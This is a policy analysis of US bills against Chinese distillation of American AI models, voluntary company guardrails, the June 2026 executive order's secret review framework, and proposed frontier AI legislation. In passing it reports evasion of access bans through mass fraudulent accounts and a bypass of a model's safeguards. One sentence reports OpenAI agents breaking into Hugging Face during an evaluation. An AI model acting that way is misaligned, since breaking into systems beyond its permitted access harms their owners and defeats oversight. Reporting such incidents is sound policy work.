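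In November a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The public evidence supports a weaker claim, that several Chinese developers copied American models on a large scale and probably benefited. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the copied answers.

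### What the two bills would do

Both bills call the offence a "model extraction attack". The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The copier must also do at least one of these things:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
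- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the answers.

The bills apply only when the copied model has private weights and an American owner. Officials may infer the copier's purpose from the volume and timing of requests, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. The bills also cover foreigners who knowingly supply accounts to users barred by a developer's location rules. They protect services that only disguise a user's location so that people in countries such as China can use the internet freely.

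The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. Under both bills, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify offenders and would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". (Huizenga first gave much of this work to the State Department, but the Foreign Affairs Committee changed that.) The main differences are in the penalties:

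| | Huizenga bill | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of several agencies votes on each offender | BIS must add every offender and its majority-owned subsidiaries |
| Attacks before the first assessment is complete | No Entity List vote | Covered |
| Blocking sanctions under IEEPA | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
| Way out | Officials can decide not to act | The President can waive the penalties after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

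The Huizenga bill's Entity List vote would therefore not cover the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, although the President could still impose sanctions for them. The office of Senator Bill Hagerty, the Tennessee Republican who leads the BLADE Act, says the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions, but the text requires both unless the President grants a waiver.

Neither bill makes distillation itself a crime. The criminal penalties apply to people who violate the sanctions, for instance by paying a blocked company. The maximum penalty under IEEPA is a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

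According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government can blacklist or sanction these companies under existing law, but by October it had not put any of them on the Entity List over distillation. The Huizenga bill would add deadlines and publicity but still let officials choose not to act. The BLADE Act would put much more pressure on them to act.

That pressure could also backfire. Johnson lists Alibaba among the companies accused of copying American models. If the Commerce Department named Alibaba as an offender, the BLADE Act would require sanctions that stop Americans from trading its shares or paying for its services. Officials who wanted to avoid that might decide the evidence against Alibaba was too weak, even though they could have named it under a law with milder penalties.

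### A university that breaks the terms

Suppose a university in Warsaw opens an account in its own name with an American AI company, pays for 50,000 answers and uses them to fine-tune a small model that summarises Polish court judgments. This breaks the company's terms, which forbid customers to train any other model on its answers, but the university has deceived nobody. MiniMax collected about 260 times as many answers.

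The university has still very likely carried out a model extraction attack under both bills. It used the answers to improve another model, and breaking the terms is enough, even without fraud. Neither definition sets a minimum number of requests or requires the new model to compete with the old one. Being in an allied country would not exempt the university either, because both bills cover any foreign person who conducts such an attack, as well as companies from China and Russia.

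If the Commerce Department identified the university, the BLADE Act would require that it be added to the Entity List and that the President freeze its American property, unless he granted a waiver. Under the Huizenga bill, officials could choose to take no action against it. A university in Michigan that did the same thing would face at most a dispute with the AI company, because neither bill applies to Americans.

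The answer could change if the Warsaw university bought a ready-made set of the model's outputs from a data broker. The Huizenga bill's conditions apply to "querying", and the university would not have queried the model. The BLADE Act uses "extraction" instead, which leaves more room to argue that the bill covers training on the outputs. An American broker would be outside both bills, although the House committees found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Sanctions could still stop those firms from selling to a developer on the sanctions list.

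Officials would probably not spend time on a summariser of court judgments, but counting on that means relying on them to ignore the words of the statute. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the Huizenga bill's aim but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. Requiring fraud would protect the university, but it would also let a large developer copy a model openly from accounts in its own name. A minimum scale of copying would be better, perhaps combined with an exemption for non-commercial research.

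Another problem with relying on terms of use is that AI companies would in effect help decide which conduct exposes foreigners to national security sanctions. A company can change its terms whenever it likes, and it can let one foreign customer distil its model while forbidding another. Supporters can answer that suing a company in Beijing for breach of contract achieves little, which is a good reason for the government to act against large campaigns but not against every breach.

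### Proof, penalties and double standards

Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer could easily make. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. Anthropic attributed Moonshot's campaign by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior staff. That evidence is plausible, but it comes from a competitor that also wants tighter export controls on China (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

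Neither bill sets a standard of proof. Both forbid the Commerce Department to reveal an AI company's confidential information in the public list without that company's permission, so outsiders might be unable to check why a name is on the list. The government has sources other than AI companies, including its intelligence agencies. Still, the BLADE Act's penalties are severe enough that the act should require officials to give an accused company a summary of the evidence and a chance to respond.

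IAPS sees a different obstacle to good evidence, which is that antitrust and privacy law may make AI companies reluctant to share information about suspicious accounts. The Huizenga bill does not address this. IAPS also wants Congress to treat these copying attacks as trade secret theft, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 intellectual property law.

Even well-aimed penalties may have little effect. The Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the Entity List. Yet the House committees report that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. The listing also does not clearly stop an American company from selling Zhipu access to a model, because BIS's cloud opinions suggest that answering a query is not an export.

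Blocking sanctions would stop such sales, but American developers mostly exclude Chinese companies already, and the copiers gained access by deception. The sanctions would do more to reduce a Chinese developer's income. According to the House report, new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which an American company could not sign with a sanctioned developer. MiniMax, which sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, would also have more to lose than a company that depends on Chinese state money.

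American developers cannot easily avoid the complaint about double standards because, as Johnson notes, media organisations and artists are suing them for training on their work without permission or payment. Fortune (2026) also questioned where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Developers can reply that reading published text differs from using thousands of false accounts to get around a ban, but a writer whose work they copied may not think the difference matters much.

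This objection weakens the intellectual property argument for the bills but not the security argument. A model that can write working attack code is just as dangerous whether or not the American model it was copied from was trained on pirated books. Congress would have a stronger case if it limited the penalties to large-scale copying of models with dangerous abilities.

### Where the bills stand

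The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Huizenga bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In June Huizenga filed a House amendment to add it to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill, while FDD Action campaigned for Congress to pass it. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

The BLADE Act has been with the Senate Banking Committee since 5 August. Its sponsors include the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto, according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (2026). Neither distillation bill is among the export measures that AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists in the final defence bill. Both bills will expire in early January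 unless Congress acts first. Scott's support could help the BLADE Act in the next Congress, as his consent helped the defence bill's chip measures in this one.

In October, Harrigan and the California Democrat George Whitesides proposed a milder alternative, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define these attacks and distinguish them from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. Also in October, Anthropic introduced technical limits that make its models' reasoning harder to copy.

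## Voluntary guardrails by AI companies and investors

AI developers, venture firms and cloud companies have adopted many limits that the law does not require, and some of them would prefer to keep these limits voluntary. Anthropic, for example, has made its models' reasoning harder to copy. The value of a voluntary limit depends on exactly what a company has promised, who checks, and what happens if the company breaks its promise.

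### The 2023 commitments and the security of weights

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden White House, among other things, to protect the weights of unreleased models. They would limit access to employees whose jobs required it, store the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats. BIS wrote similar conditions into its rule on closed weights 18 months later.

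The promise did not bar anyone from publishing weights. Meta had released its open-weight model Llama 2 three days earlier. Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS (2023) thought there should "probably be guardrails" on the wide distribution of a model that could threaten national security, but the companies had not agreed to any. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than anything already released, so they did not apply to a new model that was only as good as GPT-4.

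AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues replaced them.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score for securing model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders could not tell whether a low-scoring company had weak security or had kept its defences private.

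The research organisation RAND offered a better yardstick in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 and a few days |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
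| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber unit on a routine operation | 100 people, up to $10 million and a year |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years |

The gap between levels 3 and 4 matters most for China policy. At the rental price and speed assumed for the 50-day training run, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $110 million. A state that stole the weights for $10 million would save more than 90% of that and would not need the chips to train the model. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

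The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended security level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations were targets and do not show that Google had met them. Google also wrote that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

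In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It described them under its own standard and did not claim a RAND security level. It did not design the controls to stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders, so they fell short of level 4 by RAND's definitions.

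Each developer chooses its own security target and largely judges for itself whether it has met it. A company that misses its target faces embarrassment if the failure becomes known. The company cannot get stolen weights back, so an outside inspection before a theft would be much more useful than a penalty afterwards.

### Bans on Chinese-owned customers

American developers have also refused business that the law allows. Anthropic already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies based in China. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

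Anthropic's ban uses the same 50 per cent ownership threshold as Part 850, but applies it to customers buying a service. No export rule clearly requires the ban. Anthropic checks its customers itself, and those who break the terms mainly risk losing their accounts.

Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February 2026, which shows that determined customers will go to great lengths to get around such a ban. The ban may still have been useful, because running thousands of false accounts costs money and leaves traces, and an ordinary Chinese-owned company that cares about its reputation would probably not try.

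A ban by one company can also leave its models available through another. When OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud. A legal rule on access could have covered both companies.

### Venture firms that left China

In June 2023 the American venture firm Sequoia Capital announced that it would split by March 2024 into three independent firms that would no longer share profits or back-office work. Its Chinese arm became HongShan (HSG), and its Indian and South-East Asian arm became Peak XV. GGV Capital announced its own split in September 2023, two months after the House Select Committee on China had asked about its investments. Its American business became Notable Capital, and its Asian business became Granite Asia, based in Singapore.

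Sequoia gave commercial reasons: the shared name confused the market, and the three businesses had begun to back competing companies. Political pressure was clearly also a reason, since Congress was already debating limits on investment, but it is hard to say how much it contributed.

The splits ended the most direct ties. Sequoia's partners in California no longer earned a share of the profits from HongShan's investments, so they had less reason to help a start-up in Beijing. But the splits did not by themselves remove American money from Chinese funds. Venture firms mostly invest other people's money, and an American university endowment that had committed money to a Sequoia China fund remained an investor when the fund's manager changed its name. The splits also left in place personal contacts between former colleagues, which are among the "intangible benefits" that worry the Treasury.

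Neither firm promised the government that it would stay out of China permanently, and no outsider was responsible for checking whether it did. Part 850's conditions on stakes in private funds partly closed this gap in January 2025. They did not apply to earlier commitments, so money that was still invested after the splits could stay invested.

Sequoia's split from its Chinese arm, now HSG, did not keep another American firm from backing the same company as HSG. Benchmark invested in Manus, which HSG also backed, a year after Sequoia completed the split.

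### Reports from cloud companies

Cloud companies generally may not voluntarily disclose customers' records or content to the government, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. The bill would let these companies alert the Commerce Department to suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries.

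If Amazon noticed a customer carrying out the 50-day training run on its servers, today it would take a legal risk by handing over that customer's records. The bill would let Amazon submit the records, but Amazon could also choose not to report the customer and still collect its $11 million. Moolenaar's statement that the bill "will require" cloud companies to verify users' identity does not match the rest of the announcement, which describes reporting as voluntary.

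It is also unclear what officials could do with many of the reports, since most such rentals are legal. The bill would be much more useful alongside the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict these rentals. On its own, the bill could at least begin to show how many chips Chinese companies rent, although the count would leave out chips rented from foreign providers such as Indosat and from any American provider that chose not to report.

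### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The most ambitious voluntary arrangement for AI models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy. He had worried that the earlier policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a framework with developers, who could then choose to:

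- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the text, the review period of up to 30 days ends when the model is released to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as ending at public release. The public could wait considerably longer, because the text sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access.

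The order sets no penalty for refusing. It also says that its section on frontier models should not be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without a statute authorizing it, and the order cites none.

But another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict two Anthropic models. The order's promise therefore protects developers from a new licensing system, but agencies can still apply an existing one in new ways.

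### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the government that month. On 26 June it released them only to what it called a "small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with officials, according to Mayer Brown. The government had approved the roughly 20 partners, The Next Web (2026) reported. No American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list before.

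OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. It did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought optimal, Sobhan reported.

The request was not based on a published standard. The voluntary framework's procedures and definitions were still unpublished when the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) described them in July. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had earlier dismissed the risks and therefore not hired the experts they needed.

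Unlike the order to Anthropic, the limited release interrupted nobody's work, and it gave defenders some time with the new model before attackers could buy access. A company might reasonably choose this for itself, but that doesn't mean OpenAI did.

### When a request stops being voluntary

A request is voluntary if the company can refuse without suffering for it. By 26 June OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could, because Anthropic had received its order two weeks earlier, after officials failed to get it to pause a release. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that Anthropic and other laboratories had discussed cyber risks with the administration many times before. This cooperation had not protected them, so laboratories would now have to stay wary of government action.

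In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not use threats to make it suppress speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, judges look at the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The doctrine would help an AI developer directly only if releasing a model is protected speech, which is uncertain. But the same factors are a sensible test of whether compliance with any government request is voluntary.

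By that test, the evidence about OpenAI in June is mixed. The government had a power that it had just used, though its legality was doubtful. In its public statements, OpenAI seemed to accept something it disliked. But there is no public record of an explicit threat, and OpenAI may have valued good relations with officials enough to agree without one.

In testimony in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, publicly linked refusing voluntary tests to restrictions on a model. After that, a developer with foreign customers could hardly treat the framework as optional.

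Anthropic made promises to get the controls on its models lifted, and the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks them. These promises are among the least voluntary commitments by an AI developer, but also among the few with a clear consequence for breach.

### The lawsuit over the unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework around the start of August 2026 but did not publish it. On 1 September the nonprofit group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them. The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but does not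 want to simply trust the administration to be fair. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

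The first release in the lawsuit was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, showed. In September the two sides reached an agreement, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records that officials had found, 60 pages in total. The accompanying index, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists:

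- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority;
- 28 records, mostly emails to AI laboratories, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The emails are dated from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release, to 17 September. Officials were therefore still clearing individual customers 12 weeks after OpenAI called the practice a short-term step. The index does not name the laboratories, so it does not show whether OpenAI was still among them.

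The government has stronger reasons to withhold some of this information than the rest. Publishing the details of a cyber test could help attackers or let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. A list of partners could expose confidential business relationships. But neither reason justifies withholding a developer's rights, the deadlines for a decision or the way to challenge one. Officials could publish those parts and redact the others, although they told Protect Democracy that they could not reasonably separate anything for release.

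Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that have seen the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large developers got a preview, while open-source developers were mostly left out. Start-ups that have not seen the rules cannot plan releases around them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether a participating company may still share a model with a foreign government.

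No court was known to have ruled on the withheld records by early November. If the framework is really voluntary, publishing its terms should do the government little harm, since companies could decline them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". That fairly describes the pressure on large developers, but not the law, because no statute requires anyone to take part.

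### The argument for voluntary measures

Speed is the best argument for leaving guardrails to companies. In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, centred on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that on 3 December the companies and the President's AI task force agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If the companies meet the December deadline, auditors will be in place about three months after the commitment was signed, whereas BIS's rule on closed weights never came into operation.

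Companies also know their models better than officials do. Amazon's researchers found the way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained the new classifier. Government experts can contribute without a mandate. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's CAISI test models before release since 2024, and many other leading laboratories have since agreed to do so. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government therefore does not need coercive powers, which it could abuse to extract political concessions.

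Supporters also say that voluntary limits send less business to foreign rivals than legal bans do. A company can stop serving only the customers it considers risky, whereas a broad ban may drive away a hospital in Toronto along with a Chinese laboratory. This is a good argument for limits that a company designs itself, but a weaker one for limits requested by the US government, because a foreign customer who fears losing access will not care much whether the cause is a law or an informal request.

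### The argument against

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the September accord as "nonbinding", so companies face no fixed penalty for breaking it. A company that has not hired an auditor by 31 December will face bad publicity and perhaps an angry White House, but it will not have broken a law. Auditors may also hesitate to fail the companies that choose and pay them.

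In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), advocacy groups welcomed AI companies' recent promises of transparency but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

Competition discourages voluntary restraint. If one developer holds a model back for a month while another releases an equally capable one, the first loses customers and the public gains little safety. Similarly, a venture firm that turns down a Chinese start-up loses the deal and achieves little if another American investor takes its place. A US law can solve this problem among Americans by binding all of them, but it cannot solve it for Chinese developers or Gulf investors. The objection about foreign competition therefore applies to legislation as much as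 to voluntary limits.

Voluntary measures suit problems where failure would mostly hurt the company itself. A developer of closed models has a strong reason to protect its weights because it loses its own investment if someone steals them, although it may still spend too little on a danger that falls mainly on others. Voluntary measures suit decisions to publish powerful open weights much less well, because a developer may gain users and prestige while everyone else bears the risk. Yet the June order does little once anyone can download a model, because its partner lists and early access assume that someone can control who uses it.

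### What three bills would make compulsory

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals to replace the voluntary system for frontier models. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how a developer would get a model to the public:

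| Proposal | Who would test the model | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | The developer would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the company | The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |

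The MONITOR Act comes closest to writing the current practice into law. Under the act, OpenAI would still have needed the government's agreement to release GPT-5.6, but the requirement would have come from a statute Congress had debated in public instead of a seven-page document that outsiders cannot read.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards controlling models whose weights never leave the developer, because evaluators would test them before the company used them internally. The June order's framework focuses on release to others. It would not necessarily have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because this happened during an evaluation. But placing officials inside laboratories would also give more people access to unreleased models. The June order requires protection against insider risks when the government gets access, and stationing officials there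 permanently would require at least as much protection.

For open-weight models, a power to block release would matter more than any other part of these proposals, because release is the last point at which the government can act. It would also raise free-speech questions that courts have not settled since the encryption cases. It would not address the theft of weights, and preventing that requires security standards like RAND's and someone to check that developers meet them.

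Some AI companies support legislation. The original FRONTIER Act of July had bipartisan support and would have required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. A developer's support for a bill is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who could block a release under it and on what grounds.

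None of the three proposals is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would still take 18 months to start.
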